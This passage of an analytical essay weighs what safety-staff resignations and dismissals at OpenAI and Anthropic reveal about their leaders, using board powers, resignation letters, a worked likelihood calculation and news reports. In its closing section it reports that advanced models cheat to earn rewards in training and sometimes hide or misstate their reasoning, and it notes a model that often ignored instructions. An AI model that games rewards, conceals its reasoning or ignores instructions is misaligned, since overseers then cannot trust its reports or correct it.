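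OpenAI does better on its board, scoring 90 percent. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. In November 2023 an earlier board used an even stronger power when it dismissed Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2024) reports that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the push to remove him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The directors had the formal power to remove him, but they could not do it against a workforce that wanted him to stay. The New Yorker reports that his allies have since filled the board, and that the independent investigation into the allegations against him produced no written report.

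Outsiders can also misjudge a check because they don't know all its terms. In its public charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another developer and help it instead if that developer comes close to building human-level AI safely. Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, made this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal was closing, he found out that a private contract gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger.

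Anthropic has an unusual check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust receives the company's safety reports and deployment decisions before a model comes out, and SaferAI gave it 75 percent as an oversight body outside the board. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it kept the trust's power to elect a majority of the directors, so the trustees can choose directors who will stand up to the chief executive. This power should also protect directors from impatient shareholders, which may matter given that Guiso and colleagues found lower perceived integrity at listed companies than at similar private ones. But on almost everything other than the choice of directors, a single share held by the seven founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so public shareholders can't outvote the founders.

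## What the departures of safety staff show

Safety staff know things about a lab that outsiders don't, such as which tests it skipped and how its executives answered a warning. When they resign and explain why, outsiders can learn some of this. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and those who leave without a public explanation may know just as much.

### Who left and what they said

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April. He told Goldman that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work, but was not ready for the consequences. He also felt that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating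 power" since the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, though he admitted he had not seen what went on behind the scenes.

Leike's complaint deserves more weight than most because outsiders could later check part of it. He had said that his team struggled to get computing power, and the New Yorker's figures on the Superalignment pledge supported this claim.

Two people who resigned in 2026 also blamed leaders. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in February and criticized the company in the New York Times for putting advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared would tempt it to exploit what users confide. Her complaint was more about the business model than about catastrophic risk. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September. He accused the leading labs of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models, according to The Straits Times'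 *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

Other people gave reasons that had little to do with their leaders:

- John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work.
- Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he wanted to be independent and publish more freely. He thought that no lab was ready for AGI, OpenAI included.
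- Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about a world in peril from several crises at once. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he counted himself among those who found it hard.

Farewell messages can also be misleadingly polite. When Sutskever resigned, within days of Leike, he called OpenAI's progress miraculous, according to IT之家's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article on eight safety leaders who left the company. He had led the push to remove Altman six months earlier, so his message probably left out some of what he thought.

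The other labs have fewer well-known cases. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said that Google had acted responsibly. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. A former xAI employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a "dead org" at the company.

OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved safety teams: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024, mission alignment in February 2026 and preparedness in July 2026. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the merger as the latest in a long line of such changes. Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team before becoming OpenAI's chief futurist, also left that July.

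OpenAI defended the merger by arguing that people need to understand a model's capabilities to make good safety decisions, and its possible dangers to make good research decisions. This is plausible, and a merger could give safety staff more influence over how the company trains its models. But it could also put them under managers whose success depends on making the models more capable. It would help to know who can stop a launch. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the merger, but The Straits Times reports that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, so the company would also have had a commercial reason to hold it back.

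### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He therefore knew the company's written safety rules about as well as anyone, and he thought its "culture is broken".

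Robinson mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He calls this trial and error. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the scale of these failures grows as systems become more capable.

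Whether this makes the method bad depends on how fast the failures grow compared with the guardrails' improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has eight failures in a year and each does $1 million of damage. Better guardrails then halve the number of failures every year, while more capable models triple the damage each one does. Total damage rises from $8 million to $12 million, then to $18 million. If the damage per failure grew by only half each year, the total would fall, and trial and error would be working. Even then, one failure might eventually be so large that nobody would get the chance to learn from it.

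Robinson wants labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". He is partly right. Nuclear engineers could teach a lab to have a second team confirm that an alert is harmless before a test continues, which might have helped in the Hugging Face incident. But nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave under most conditions, and nobody can yet do that for a large AI model. The nuclear industry also learned a good deal from its own accidents, including Chernobyl.

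Robinson does not accuse OpenAI's leaders of being insincere, and he wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". Leaders who care a great deal about safety might still choose trial and error because they believe real use exposes dangers that planners miss. His essay is therefore weak evidence that the leaders don't care about safety. It is better evidence that the safety culture is inadequate, because he could observe that culture himself. It is also some evidence of enacted tone, because he describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", and executives decide when to launch.

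OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. If OpenAI keeps that commitment, it will have addressed much of Robinson's complaint about pace.

### The three dismissals

The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni became public two days before Robinson's essay appeared. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside group METR.

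The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and told him so only verbally. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI faulted her for gaining access to an executive's email. The letter by Korbak and colleagues says that she had this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

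Balesni says OpenAI thought he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to monitors. The letter says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and coordinated the work with board members and top executives. All three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about the monitoring of Astra.

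OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), the company refers to "a significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what the letter describes, but it has not said what the breach was. Achiam, by then a former employee, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but asked what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

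Outsiders can't settle this. Even a careful lab has to protect its secrets, partly because thieves could misuse its models, and it may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees. Open criticism alone probably does not explain the dismissals. Korbak had posted in September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he could say so, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on the speed of AI development, so he was one of hundreds of critics at the company.

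The charge that OpenAI retaliated against staff for working closely with outside evaluators is more plausible, and the company's later conduct can provide evidence for or against it. On September 12, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. After the dismissals, OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. If those assessors get the access he promised, retaliation will look less likely.

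The dismissals may also make later evidence less reliable. Korbak et al. say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If staff don't know what they are allowed to say, fewer complaints will reach the public, and OpenAI could seem to have improved even if it hasn't.

### How much a departure should count

Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that a lab's leaders neglect safety. Suppose also that each member of the safety staff has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a year if the leaders neglect safety, and a 10 percent chance if they don't. A departure then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of neglect.

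The odds of neglect start at 30 to 70. One departure doubles them to 60 to 70, a probability of 46 percent. A second, independent departure doubles them again to 120 to 70, or 63 percent. But if the second person left because the first one did, or because one reorganization abolished both their jobs, the second departure adds less. If it multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, the probability would be only 51 percent.

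This calculation ignores everyone who stayed. Under the same assumptions, a person has a 90 percent chance of staying under careful leaders and an 80 percent chance of staying under negligent ones, so each person who stays lowers the probability of neglect a little. The table shows the probability of neglect when two people leave independently from teams of different sizes.

| Size of safety team | Leave | Stay | Probability that leaders neglect safety |
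|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 28 | 6% |

Two departures from a team of 30 are evidence in the leaders' favor, because even careful leaders would expect to lose about three people. News reports usually give the number of departures but not the size of the team. A lab with no safety staff would have no safety resignations, so a lack of resignations at a lab with few safety staff is not reassuring.

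Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 were left, after a steady exodus that year. By his count, nearly half had left in roughly eight months. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI keeps 67 percent of its hires for at least two years and Anthropic keeps 80 percent. At OpenAI's rate, if departures were steady, about 4 people in a group of 30 would leave in eight months, compared with the roughly 14 Kokotajlo described.

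The comparison is rough, since SignalFire's estimate covers all kinds of staff and Kokotajlo is a critic who did his own counting. But ordinary turnover can't easily explain a gap this large. Kokotajlo said that people were "individually giving up", but the 14 departures aren't independent pieces of evidence, because everyone who left had lived through the same boardroom crisis, and many through the end of Superalignment. They are better treated as a few pieces of evidence about how OpenAI's leaders handled those events. One of those who left, Schulman, had praised the leaders.

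### What distorts the evidence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox revealed the terms that month, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, although Vox obtained company documents he had signed that allowed it.

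Outsiders can learn very little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before then, because satisfied and dissatisfied employees had the same reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. His willingness to give it up is good evidence that he believed what he said, but he could still have been wrong.

Money can affect later critics as well. 爱范儿 reports that after Robinson's essay, one reader proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. The reader suspected that people discover their principles once they are rich. That may well happen, but a rich person can have good reasons for a complaint that a poorer colleague couldn't afford to make. A critic who still holds shares stands to lose money if the criticism hurts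 the company, so disclosure would sometimes make a critic more believable.

Rival labs compete for safety researchers, and someone with a good offer may leave over a small grievance or none. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, which suggests that they preferred Anthropic's approach to safety but doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders were careless. Burnout is also hard to interpret, because safety staff may get as exhausted at a conscientious lab that investigates every alarm as at a careless one that leaves them to fix its mistakes.

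Reporters also choose which departures to write about. A researcher who resigns with a warning may get an essay in The Atlantic, while one who leaves to spend more time with their children gets only a farewell message. In a large enough lab, some people will leave angry whatever the leaders are like, and reporters can find them as easily as they can find ignored warnings.

### Those who stay

People who remain at a lab may be just as worried as those who leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that loyal members of an organization are more inclined than others to stay and complain. Safety researchers may also stay because they think the lab would be more dangerous without them.

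*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe their company's strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

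Much of this concerns a technical problem that careful leaders would face too. The models have become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Staff who report this may work at a lab where people can speak honestly. But two of the complaints are about leaders. Employees who know the possible consequences of releasing the models fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and several think executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are.

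Altman has publicly endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has publicly called for the industry to slow down. But their staff worry about what these executives will do when a release would bring in a lot of money.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is better evidence than the promise, but it would be stronger if outsiders knew how long it lasted and what the company gave up.

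Two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and Mills's sources, like the people who wrote resignation letters, chose to speak. An anonymous survey of all safety staff, of the kind mentioned in the EU's code of practice, would also reach those who are content or too cautious to speak publicly, but it would miss everyone who had already left. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. If the most worried people leave, the survey results could improve even if the lab is no safer.
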